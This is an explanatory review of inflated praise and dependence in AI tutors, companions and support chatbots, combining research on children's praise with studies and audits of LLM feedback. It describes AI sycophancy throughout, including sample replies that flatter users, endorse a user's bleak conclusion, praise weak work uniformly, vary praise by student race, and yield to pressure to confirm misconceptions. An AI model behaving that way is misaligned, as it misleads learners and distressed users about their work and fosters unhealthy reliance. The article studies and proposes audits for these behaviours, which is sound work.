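# Inflated praise and dependence in AI companion and tutoring products

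## What these products are and what counts as inflated praise and dependence

AI tutors, AI companions and mental health support chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is software trained on a very large body of text to generate replies. All of them comment on what users tell them, such as an answer, a decision, a story or a mood. Researchers have found that these comments are often more favourable than the facts warrant. They have also begun to test whether overly favourable comments lead people to misjudge their own abilities, give up sooner on hard work, or rely on the product more than is good for them.

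### The products

A tutor explains a subject, sets problems and comments on answers. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of LLM feedback on statistics exams, includes a typical exchange in which a student's answer was not correct. The model's comment began with "Good work" and then reminded the student that a complete answer addresses every part of the question. A student who skimmed the comment would see the praise and could miss the correction.

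*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented reply to show how such an app can flatter. The user has a hard day ahead and has earlier told the companion about a stressful meeting. The reply recalls the meeting, ties it to today's challenge and adds "you've always been resilient", which judges the user's character from a couple of anecdotes.

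Support chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa offer help with distress. Du and colleagues also invented an exchange that shows what can go wrong with this kind of chatbot. A user writes that failing an exam has ruined their whole future, and the reply begins "You're probably right". The reply is at fault because it agrees with a bleak conclusion that one exam cannot support, even though it contains no praise.

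People also use general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for all of these purposes, so the way a company markets a product doesn't reliably show how people use it. In a survey of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among US adults, 4% use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

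### Inflated praise

Praise is a positive evaluation of a person's traits, actions or work. Inflated praise is stronger than the work or conduct warrants, and it takes two forms.

One sign of inflated praise is extreme wording. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, asked 106 primary school teachers what they would say to imaginary pupils who had done well in an exam. Coders counted praise as inflated if it contained an adverb or adjective that signalled a very positive evaluation, as in "Incredibly well done", and as modest otherwise, as in "Well done". By that rule, 18% of the teachers' praise was inflated. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure whether the praise was deserved. The imaginary pupils had earned one of the highest grades in the class, so a teacher could justify calling their results "fantastic".

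The other form of inflated praise is modest praise given regardless of quality. A tutor that attaches "Good work" to every answer overpraises the bad ones and gives students no sign of which ones were good. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared the comments of instructors and three LLMs on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. For answers the instructor had graded between 0 and 2 out of 10, 22.6% of the instructors' comments contained praise, compared with 47 to 57% of the LLMs'. The researchers also scored the tone of each comment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The instructors' average rose from −0.07 for the weakest answers to +0.45 for the strongest, while the LLMs' tone was positive throughout and hardly changed. Some of the praise for weak answers may have been deserved, since the researchers identified praise by matching phrases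 such as "you cover", and a poor answer can still cover something. The flat tone is harder to excuse, because the same models gave numerical grades that followed the instructors' fairly closely (correlations of about 0.8). They could tell good answers from bad but hardly adjusted the tone of their comments to match.

What an answer warrants also depends on who gave it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, gave models the same kind of simple arithmetic problem with different users attached. They judged an enthusiastic "Great job" suitable for a five-year-old and excessive for an engineer. Their definition puts this into a formula:

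excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

The more a contribution exceeds what one would expect from that person, the more praise it warrants, up to a ceiling. Praise below the warranted amount counts as zero excess. The researchers sorted replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 into tenths by how much praise each case warranted. From the lowest tenth to the highest, warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. On this scale, the model gave too much praise in the cases that warranted the least and too little in those that warranted the most.

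No formula can determine how much praise is too much. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two US schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to mark replies as excessive or not. They agreed moderately, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whoever builds or buys a tutor for eight-year-olds has to decide how much encouragement suits that age, and write it down, before anyone can call the tutor's praise inflated.

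Praise also differs in its target, and any kind can be inflated. Person praise is about what someone is ("you're brilliant"), process praise is about what they did ("you checked each step"), and outcome praise is about what they produced ("that's a strong argument").

Warmth and politeness are different from inflated praise. "I understand why you feel that way" is kind but doesn't evaluate anything. "Keep at it" is encouragement, and Schoneveld and Brummelman's coders did not count it as praise. Telling a student that her second step is right, her third is wrong, and she already knows the rule she needs to fix it is accurate encouragement if all of it is true. Designers can vary warmth and approval separately. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments in which every version of a chatbot had the same instructions on tone and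 style, and only its treatment of the user's views differed.

Users may not clearly separate empathy from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study of how people perceive flattering AI, found a link between seeming empathetic and seeming sycophantic, and that people associate one facet of sycophancy, excitement, with good qualities. A satisfaction survey will therefore not show whether a product's praise is accurate.

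### Where praise sits within sycophancy

AI sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the facts support. The word originally described human behaviour, where it implies a motive. Du and colleagues point out that an AI system has no such motive, and that its sycophancy arises from training data, training objectives and design.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Most of the research concerns positions, with 44 papers on models that openly endorse a user's factual or logical error and only 12 on open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. The study also asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).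 Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

Praise and agreement are different behaviours. A model can call an argument clever while saying it is wrong, or confirm a correct answer without praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours inside the model, and Ye and colleagues report that researchers can increase or decrease each independently. This distinction matters when reading a vendor's claim of low sycophancy. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which examines how models handle requests for personal advice. A school could not tell from either result whether a tutor overpraises essays.

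"Validation" is also ambiguous. It can mean telling someone that their feelings are understandable, that their opinion is right, or that what they did was right. A support chatbot has good reason to tell someone in distress that their feelings are understandable, but that reason doesn't apply to endorsing their opinions or actions.

### Reliance, dependence and heavy use

Functional reliance means using the AI for tasks or decisions that users could handle, or should learn to handle, themselves. Emotional dependence means needing the AI for comfort or approval, with distress at separation or difficulty cutting down. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student who cannot start an essay without a chatbot may feel no attachment to it, and someone who is miserable when a companion app goes offline may still do all their own work.

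The LLM-D12, a twelve-item questionnaire, makes a similar distinction. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) describes one half as covering the use of LLMs in thinking, judgement and decisions, and the other as covering how socially responsive and engaging people find them. An item from the first half, which *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) prints in English, reads "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The social half covers something weaker than emotional dependence, since a person can find a chatbot engaging and not miss it.

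Frequent use proves neither condition. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs of attachment and reliance, each on a scale from none to severe. Someone who has pleasant routines with the AI but an independent sense of worth counts as only mildly attached. Reliance is moderate when the person has difficulty functioning without the AI and is distressed when it is unavailable, which mixes functional reliance with a sign of emotional dependence. Sharma and colleagues also note that losing a skill does not necessarily mean losing control over one's life. For example, few people who use GPS miss navigating by the stars. Tutoring is different because the student is there to learn the skill.

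Nguyen and colleagues call reliance on a companion overreliance when it becomes "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing", and they assess harm separately. In 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, they found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%. A single such behaviour anywhere in a long conversation was enough to count, so the 63.2% figure is not a rate of dependence.

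### What one student's results can show

Mina, an imaginary student, practises statistics with an AI tutor for a month. She leaves the exam expecting 80 marks and gets 55. Calibration is the match between how well people think they did and how well they did, and Mina's is off by 25 marks. Self-efficacy is her belief that she can carry out a particular task, such as choosing the right test for a set of data. It is narrower than self-esteem, which concerns her worth as a whole. Persistence is continuing to work on a hard problem instead of skipping it. Unaided performance is how well she does without the AI. Her exam mark measures this if chatbots were banned, unlike the practice scores she got while using the tutor.

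Self-efficacy, calibration and marks can move in different directions. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, 2025) describes an "artificial confidence" that some users gain from positive AI feedback, even when it is generic or plainly flattering. Such confidence would raise Mina's self-efficacy but make her calibration worse. It might also keep her practising through a hard week, and if the practice lifted her mark to 70, a little overconfidence would have helped her. A company that reports only that students feel more confident has left out the calibration and marks needed to judge whether the praise helped them.

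### Trials and effect sizes

Researchers use randomised trials to measure the effect of the praise itself. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 200 of 400 students like Mina to a tutor that gives inflated praise, and the other 200 to the same tutor with accurate praise. The two groups should be alike at the start apart from random variation, so a difference in exam marks beyond what that variation would produce is an effect of the praise. A survey that finds heavy users of companion apps are lonely cannot show whether the apps made them lonely or lonely people sought out the apps.

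Trials use different tests and scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size (written d, or in SD units), which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the accurate-praise group averages 64 marks and the other 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.2, which is usually called small. About 58% of the accurate-praise group would then beat the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Detecting small effects requires large trials. With 200 students in each group, a trial would miss a true effect of 0.2 about half the time, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

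An average can also hide opposite effects in different children. *Parental praise and children's exploration* reports a virtual reality experiment in which modest praise led children with lower self-esteem to explore more and those with higher self-esteem to explore less.

### The causal chain

The concern about these products is that training and business targets shape their feedback, which changes what people think of themselves and how hard they try, and that these changes affect how much people rely on the product.

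The strength of the evidence differs from link to link. Of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate higher, is the main cause of sycophancy. This is informed opinion that needs to be tested by experiments. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement, or how much people use it. They present most of the causal links between such business targets and harm as hypotheses for others to test. The effect on users has experimental support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people and found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility.

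The last link, from self-view to reliance, is the hardest to establish, partly because the causation may run the other way. Saracini and colleagues cite studies in which people with lower self-efficacy were more likely to rely on AI in the first place. People may also return to a flattering product simply because flattery is pleasant, with no change in how they see themselves. Inflated praise could either reduce or increase use. Mina may close the tutor and stop practising if the praise persuades her that she has mastered statistics, but she will open it more often if she learns to distrust any answer it has not approved.

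## Deciding which praise is worth giving

Assessing a tutor's comments requires a standard. Psychologists studied praise between people long before chatbots existed, mostly in experiments with schoolchildren, and their results support some rules for praise much better than others.

### Inflated praise and the choice of harder tasks

Adults give more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 712 Dutch adults, most of them parents, what they would say to six imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. Three of the children had high self-esteem and three had low ("Sarah is often unhappy with herself"). Coders used the same wording rule as in the study of teachers' praise, and counted 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem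 as inflated, against 18% for the others (d = 0.46).

The same pattern appeared when the researchers filmed 114 parents giving their own children, aged 7 to 11, a dozen arithmetic problems at home. In about five minutes, the parents praised their children six times on average, and a quarter of that praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more of the inflated praise (a correlation of −0.23), even after the researchers controlled for how many problems each child solved.

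A third study tested the effects of such praise. At a Dutch science museum, 240 children aged 8 to 12 filled in a self-esteem questionnaire and then copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. They believed that a professional painter in another room was looking at their drawings, but there was no painter. Each child received one of three notes at random: "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", "You made a beautiful drawing!" or a note without praise. The children then chose four more figures to draw, each time picking an easy or a difficult one. The experimenter had told them they might make many mistakes on the difficult figures but would learn a lot.

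On average, the praise made no difference. Its effect depended on the child's self-esteem, and a pattern this strong would appear by chance in only about one study in 80. Compared with the modest note, the word "incredibly" led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer difficult figures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The decrease was statistically reliable only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem, and the increase only for those more than 0.5 above. If self-esteem scores follow a bell curve, the praise discouraged about one child in ten and encouraged about three in ten.

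The researchers think "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that a child with low self-esteem fears not meeting next time. They did not measure that fear, but they checked two other explanations and found no support for either. The children thought the inflated note was as sincere as the modest one, and neither note made them think the painter rated their ability low.

The experiment tested a single phrase once, and differences in the effect of praise by self-esteem accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the children's choices. The virtual reality experiment on exploration, mentioned earlier, makes the result more believable because there, too, modest praise helped children with lower self-esteem and held back those with higher self-esteem.

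Brummelman and colleagues suggest that adults save inflated praise for children with high self-esteem. This is poor advice for a tutoring product, which would have to guess each child's self-esteem and would still mislead confident children about their work. It is easier to apply their finding that parents gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, whom it is most likely to discourage. A tutor does the same when it answers "I'm useless at this" with superlatives.

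### Praise for ability and praise for effort

The best-known experiments on praise compare praise for intelligence with praise for effort. *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six studies of American children aged about ten. In the first, 128 children worked on pattern puzzles and heard that they had done very well. Some also heard "You must be smart at these problems" and others "You must have worked hard at these problems", while a control group heard nothing more.

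The children then said what kind of problem they would like next. Of those praised for intelligence, 67% preferred problems that would let them do well or look smart over problems they would learn from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort and about half of the control group. The children then tried a much harder set, and all of them were told they had done "a lot worse". On a final set, as easy as the first, the children praised for intelligence solved 0.92 fewer problems than they had at the start. Those praised for effort solved 1.21 more, and the control group hardly changed. The children also rated how much they would like to take the puzzles home, on a scale from 1 to 6. The intelligence group averaged 3.25, the effort group 4.53 and the control group 4.30. Praise for intelligence lowered this rating, but praise for effort did not detectably raise it.

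In another of the studies, the children reported their scores to a child in another state whom they did not know. Of those praised for intelligence, 38% overstated their score, compared with 13% of those praised for effort.

The harm appeared only after failure. In two further studies, Mueller and Dweck questioned children right after they succeeded and found no differences in enjoyment, desire to continue or expectations. A company that asks students how they feel just after a correct answer could therefore miss this harm.

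These experiments tested the wording of praise and did not compare true praise with false. Mueller and Dweck told all the children that they had solved at least 80% of the problems they answered, whatever their real score. On average, the children in the first study had solved about two thirds of those they attempted. Brummelman's painter did not exist, so his notes did not depend on the quality of the drawings.

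Brummelman and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment of theirs in which person praise such as "You're great!" also made children feel ashamed when they went on to fail, especially those with low self-esteem. *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) suggests that children may reason that if success meant they were smart, failure must mean they are dumb.

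Later studies have supported Mueller and Dweck only in part. Corpus and Lepper (2007) gave puzzles to 93 fourth and fifth graders and found that, after a failure, person praise lowered girls' motivation, while praise for the process or the product raised it. Boys showed few effects. Among 76 preschool children, all three kinds of praise helped. *Not all praise is equal*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, describes a 2022 study by De Meester and colleagues in which 176 children practised physical skills. Those praised for their effort and perseverance chose harder tasks after failing than those who received neutral praise. But when Li and Bates repeated the comparison in 2019 with students aged 9 to 13 in China, process praise had no advantage over person praise.

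Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, did not find the difference either. Over video calls, 150 American children aged 7 and 8 completed two online puzzles and heard "You finished the puzzle!" One group heard nothing more. The other four also heard one of these remarks:

- "You must be good at puzzles."
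- "You must have worked hard on that puzzle."
- "It must have been an easy puzzle for you."
- "It must have been easy to rotate and fit those pieces together."

All the children then ran out of time on a harder puzzle. In the preregistered comparisons, person and process praise led to the same persistence and self-evaluations, and so did the two remarks about ease. In an exploratory analysis, children persisted more after process praise than after no comment (d = 0.61). With 30 children in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects and would have missed a true difference of 0.5 about half the time. The kind of praise may still matter, but differences as large as those of 1998, which were around a full standard deviation, now look unusual.

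Corpus and Good warn that adolescents may hear "you worked hard" as a consolation prize, and they recommend praising other parts of the process, such as the strategy a student chose. Adding praise for the person, such as "you're so smart", may undo some of the benefit of praising the process. Corpus and Good report that in Zentall and Morris's experiment with kindergarteners, *Good job, you're so smart* (2010), persistence fell when as little as a quarter of the praise was about the person.

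None of these studies found that person praise worked better than process praise after a failure, and several found that it worked worse. Process praise is therefore the sensible default, but the evidence is too weak to promise a school that it will raise persistence.

### Feedback, performance and information

Praise is a form of feedback, and feedback does not reliably improve performance. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Neither sampling error nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain this.

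*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) breaks down the same meta-analysis, using a slightly smaller set of 470 effects, of which 32% were negative. The average effect was 0.09 when feedback included praise about the task and 0.34 when it did not. Feedback that told people how they had changed since their last attempt had an average effect of 0.55. These averages come from different studies with different tasks, so they don't prove that adding praise to a useful comment makes it less effective, though some experimental evidence suggests that it might. Hattie and Timperley cite work by Ruth Butler in which written comments alone led to learning gains, while marks, comments with marks, and praise did not.

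In their view, feedback is useful when it helps a learner answer three questions: what the goal is, how the work compares with it, and what to do next. They sort comments into four levels by what they address:

| Level | What the comment addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is correct or complete | "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles" |
| Process | The method behind the work | Advice to revise a draft by looking again at its descriptive words |
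| Self-regulation | How learners check and direct their own work | A reminder to compare the first paragraph with what the student knows about opening an argument |
| Self | The learner as a person | "You are a great student" |

Hattie and Timperley judge comments on process and self-regulation the most useful for deep learning, and comments on the self the least useful. "You are a great student" would fit many different essays, so it doesn't help a student decide which paragraphs to keep or rewrite. It may also turn her attention from the essay to her reputation. They put "Great effort" in the same group as "Good girl", even though it mentions something the student did. A designer who replaces "You're so clever" with "Great effort" therefore changes what is praised but still gives the student nothing she can use.

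Praise also becomes less informative when a tutor gives it too freely. Suppose a tutor writes "Great essay" on 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones. If a student who thought her essay was equally likely to be good or bad gets this comment, she can raise her estimate of the chance that it is good from 50% to 75%. If the tutor writes it on 90% of the bad essays too, her estimate should stay at 50%.

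Undeserved praise may also encourage self-handicapping, in which people create obstacles for themselves so that they will have an excuse if they fail. Hattie and Timperley cite research linking the two. Berglas and Jones, who studied self-handicapping in the 1970s, traced it to a history of generous rewards that left people unsure what they had been rewarded for.

### The case for encouragement

Learners need encouragement from a tutor as well as correction. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory, self-efficacy has four sources: people's own successes and failures, watching others like themselves succeed, what other people tell them they can do (which Bandura called verbal persuasion), and bodily states such as nerves or calm. A student who believes she can solve a problem is more likely to keep at it, so a tutor that persuades her may keep her working long enough to succeed. But Bandura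 thought persuasion was weaker than experience, and warned that failure soon undoes an unrealistic boost in confidence.

In some experiments, praise for ability worked better than praise for effort. Mueller and Dweck acknowledge earlier work by Schunk in which it sometimes raised children's self-efficacy more. They also cite an experiment by Miller, Brickman and Bolen in which children who heard that they had excellent ability in mathematics improved more than those who heard that they had worked hard. Mueller and Dweck reply that these studies looked mainly at children who were succeeding. If they are right, their own results apply best to students who are about to fail at something. A good tutor sets hard problems, so its students will often be in that position.

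Learners like praise. In one sample of adolescents that Hattie and Timperley cite, 64% wanted quiet, private praise for academic success, 26% wanted loud, public praise, and 10% preferred their teachers to say nothing. Positive feedback can make students more likely to return to an activity. It seems to motivate people most on tasks they want to do, while negative feedback motivates them more on tasks they have to do, so a hobbyist learning Italian may need a different tutor from a student on a compulsory statistics course. Hattie and Timperley add that students who want feedback don't necessarily benefit from it.

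A tutor can be both encouraging and accurate by giving a reason that the student can check. If the tutor writes "You can do this!", she has to take its word for it. "You solved the last two of these without a hint, so try this one before you ask for help" is just as encouraging, and it draws on her own successes, which in Bandura's theory are a stronger source of self-efficacy than verbal encouragement. The tutor should write this only if she did solve the last two without a hint.

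### From children to adults

Most of this evidence comes from children under 13, but many tutor users and most companion users are older. Brummelman and colleagues expect inflated praise to matter less as people age, because adults depend less on other people's evaluations, but they did not test this.

The few results from adults are mixed. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues cite a study in which college students reported more interest in a task for its own sake after process praise than after person praise, but were no more likely to take extra puzzles home. *Are students' math and verbal motivational beliefs malleable?* (2024) reports that 109 college students valued verbal work more after praise for their verbal performance, but found no such benefit in mathematics. Corpus and Good mention a study in which praise caused negative emotions when it did not match the learner's experience of the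 task.

Older learners may also infer from praise what a teacher thinks of their ability. Hattie and Timperley describe studies by Meyer and colleagues in which older students took praise for a success as a sign that the teacher thought their ability was low, and criticism after a failure as a sign that the teacher thought it was high. Younger children took both at face value.

The claims about self-esteem and choosing harder tasks are therefore uncertain for adults. The argument about information applies to them much better, because a comment that would fit any essay is as useless to an adult as to a child. None of these experiments resembles months of daily conversation with an AI companion, which may praise a user's character hundreds of times without referring to any task.

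### A four-part standard

An assessor can hold a tutor's praise to four requirements:

| Praise should be | How to check |
|---|---|
| True | Would a competent teacher, looking at this work and knowing the student's level, agree with every claim? |
| Specific | Could the student point to the sentence, step or choice that the comment praises? |
| About the work | Does the comment evaluate what the student did or made, and not what kind of person the student is? |
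| Varying with quality | Does better work from the same kind of student get more favourable comments? |

The support for these requirements is uneven. In a field experiment in primary school maths lessons, cited by Corpus and Good, specific praise led to more time on task and a higher self-concept than general praise. Studies of person and process praise give mixed but mostly favourable results for praise about the work. The case for true praise rests less on experiments. Corpus and Good report that children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance had lower achievement and more depression, but cause and effect may be hard to separate. The better argument is that a student who believes false praise will misjudge her work, and one who doesn't will discount the next comment, even if it is accurate. The last requirement follows from the arithmetic of the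 "Great essay" example.

Here is a weak essay by an imaginary 14-year-old, who has had to argue for a change at school:

> School should start at ten. Teenagers need about nine hours of sleep and I get six. My friends are tired too. If school started later, everyone's marks would go up.

A bad comment would be:

> What a powerful essay! You're a naturally gifted writer, and your argument is incredibly convincing. Maybe add a little more evidence.

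The argument isn't convincing, so the praise is false. It names nothing in the essay, and "naturally gifted" is about the student. The one useful remark comes last, and it doesn't say which claim needs the evidence. A better comment would be:

> Your first sentence makes your position clear, and comparing nine hours with six quickly shows the reader the problem. The last sentence needs support, because nothing here connects more sleep with better marks. You could look for a school that moved its start time and see whether its results improved. You could then reread the essay as a parent who has to leave for work at eight, and consider what that parent would ask you.

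This comment praises two things the student can find on the page. It then identifies the weakest claim, suggests how to support it, and gives her a way to check the essay herself.

The assessor can't judge the fourth requirement from one comment. To test it, she could add a sound study of start times and an answer to the working parent to the essay, then resubmit it as if from the same student. The tutor should praise the new evidence and drop its criticism of the last sentence. If its praise is equally enthusiastic for both versions, the tutor fails the requirement, even if each comment looks reasonable by itself.

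## Measuring whether a system praises too much

Resubmitting an improved essay shows how a tutoring system treats one student. To find out whether the system overpraises in general, an assessor can run an audit that compares its praise with teachers' praise on many pieces of work of known quality.

### The audit procedure

1. Collect strong and weak answers to the same assignment, from students at the same level. At least two teachers should grade each answer independently.
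2. Obtain comments on every answer from teachers and from the system. The system should run with the vendor's own instructions, because these may ask for praise.
3. Label the comments. Two people who don't know who or what wrote a comment should note whether it contains praise, what it praises, how strong the wording is and whether the praise is true.
4. Compare the share of comments that contain praise at each level of quality.

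A single praise rate for all the work would be misleading, because an excellent class earns a lot of praise. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) had seven LLMs assess lesson plans by 35 groups of trainee teachers. Every model praised all 35 plans. Each report covered five criteria, and one compliment anywhere in it was enough for the plan to count as praised. A rate of 100% can't show whether the good plans received more praise than the poor ones.

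Here is an example with invented numbers. Teachers praise 80 of 100 strong answers and 23 of 100 weak ones, while a system praises 90 and 52. If half of all work is strong, the chance that a praised answer is strong is:

- for the teachers, 80 / (80 + 23) = 78%
- for the system, 90 / (90 + 52) = 63%

Before any feedback, the student would put the chance at 50%, so she learns much less from the system's praise than from a teacher's. She learns slightly more when the system withholds praise than when a teacher does, but the system withholds it less often. Of the 58 answers the system doesn't praise, 48 are weak (83%), compared with 77 of the 97 that teachers don't praise (79%).

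These percentages depend on how much of the class's work is strong. If only a fifth is, they fall to 47% for the teachers and 30% for the system. But the teachers are still 3.5 times as likely to praise a strong answer as a weak one, and the system 1.7 times. This ratio is therefore better for comparing products tested on different classes. A system that praised 103 of the 200 answers at random would match the teachers' overall rate exactly, but its ratio would be about 1 because its praise would be unrelated to the quality of the answers.

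The number of answers matters too. With 100 weak answers, the gap between 52% and 23% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 20, the margin would be about 29 points, as large as the gap.

### Praise for strong and weak work

The invented rates for weak answers are close to real ones. The computer science study by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, used 50 questions answered by 79 students. Three models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemini) received each question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, but not the instructor's grade. The table gives the share of the models' comments that contained each element. The weakest answers are those the instructor graded 0 to 2 out of 10.

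| Element | Instructors, all answers | LLMs, all answers | Instructors, weakest answers | LLMs, weakest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 63.7% | 78–87% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| A misconception pointed out | 15.0% | 5–7% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| A suggestion for improvement | 15.8% | 75–92% | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The LLMs' praise rates were 14 to 23 points above the instructors' across all answers. The gap was 24 to 34 points on the weakest answers, so the overall figure understated the excess praise for those answers. Longer comments can't explain the gap, because the LLMs averaged only 23 to 28 words and the instructors averaged 59.

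On the weakest answers, the LLMs' average tone was between +0.17 and +0.26, while the instructors' was slightly negative. Across all answers, the LLMs' tone was positive in more than 80% of comments, and the instructors' was negative in about a third. The LLMs' comments rarely identified what a student had misunderstood. A student with a confused answer would typically learn what she had left out and how to improve the answer, often after a compliment. The data come from one university, and the models date from 2025, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with the model the vendor uses.

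A study of essays seems to show the reverse. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, FEEDTYPE, from 1,966 paragraphs of first-year college writing. They sorted comments by teachers and six LLMs into seven types, including praise. In the composition course, praise made up 42% of the teacher's comments to higher-performing students and 27% of those to lower-performing students. When the LLMs were given only basic instructions, praise made up at most 0.2% of their comments at every draft stage.

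Much of this conflict comes from the labels. Zhao and colleagues let a comment count as both praise and criticism. Almousa and colleagues gave each comment one label, and any correction or request took priority over praise. For example, they labeled a teacher's comment as a request for more detail even though it began "This is a great beginning." FEEDTYPE therefore counts a comment as praise only if it contains nothing else, and LLMs seldom comment on a paragraph without making a suggestion. The labels may not explain everything, though, because the three LLM comments that the study prints as examples contain no praise.

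An audit should assess first drafts, revisions and final drafts separately, because the share of praise can vary widely between them. In the same course, praise made up 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts, 38% on revisions and 85% on final drafts. The essays had presumably improved, but the teacher also had less reason to ask for changes when no further draft was due.

In a mock statistics exam in Munich, GPT-4 varied its praise with the marks. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* analysed 276 of its comments to 70 students on four questions. Short personal remarks such as "Well done!" appeared in 68% of the comments but made up only 3% of the text. They were far more common for students with full marks than for those with none. The platform's standard instructions told the model to "consistently use positive, motivating language", so the vendor's wording may have caused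 some of the praise.

The "Good work" comment mentioned earlier came from this exam. The student had picked two of the three correct options and missed the third. The comment begins by describing the answer as almost correct but incomplete, and "Good work" appears only in the last sentence. An audit that sorted answers into right and wrong would record this as praise for a wrong answer, so the grades need to allow for partly correct work. Students who gave the same answer also received noticeably different comments, so an assessor should collect several comments from the system on each answer.

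### Praise and the student's identity

A system can also adjust its praise to who the student is instead of how good the work is. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four LLMs the same 600 essays by American eighth-graders and varied one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American." They looked for words the models used more often under one description than another.

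When the description said that the student was Black rather than White, the comments used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often and "unclear" less often. Students described as Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled also received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. But when the description said that the student fell short of academic standards, the comments corrected spelling and grammar more often, while the same essay received words such as "compelling" and "excellent" when the student was said to exceed those standards.

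Tan and colleagues measured the size of these shifts by calculating the share of feedback made up of the 20 words most typical of each description. Calling a student unmotivated raised that share from 5.8% to about 10%, and calling a student Black raised it from 1.0% to 2.9%. The word lists include "let's" and "systemic", so they measure stereotyped language in general, not only praise. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers supplied only a name associated with a race or gender.

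How much praise an answer deserves can depend on the student's age, but not on their race. An assessor can check whether a system's praise changes when it shouldn't by submitting the same answers with different student profiles. This test matters most for a tutor with access to school records, because it could base its praise on the student's record instead of the essay.

### Yielding under pressure

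A tutor may give an accurate first comment and then abandon it when the student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for measuring this. Its 360 "trap families" cover six subjects, and each family is built around a common misconception. One LLM wrote the traps and another checked them.

In each test dialogue, a simulated student states the misconception and the tutor replies. The student then presses the tutor to agree, and only the tutor's second reply counts. The pressure takes one of three forms. The student may use advanced terms that don't fit the lesson, such as relativity in a question about basic mechanics. She may also cite her notes or her teacher, or ask the tutor not to tell her that she is wrong. Each form has three versions that vary how sure the student sounds, so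 every family yields nine dialogues.

Kasneci and Kasneci tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the families. In 14.1% of 4,529 usable replies, the tutor endorsed the misconception or made the correction unclear.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
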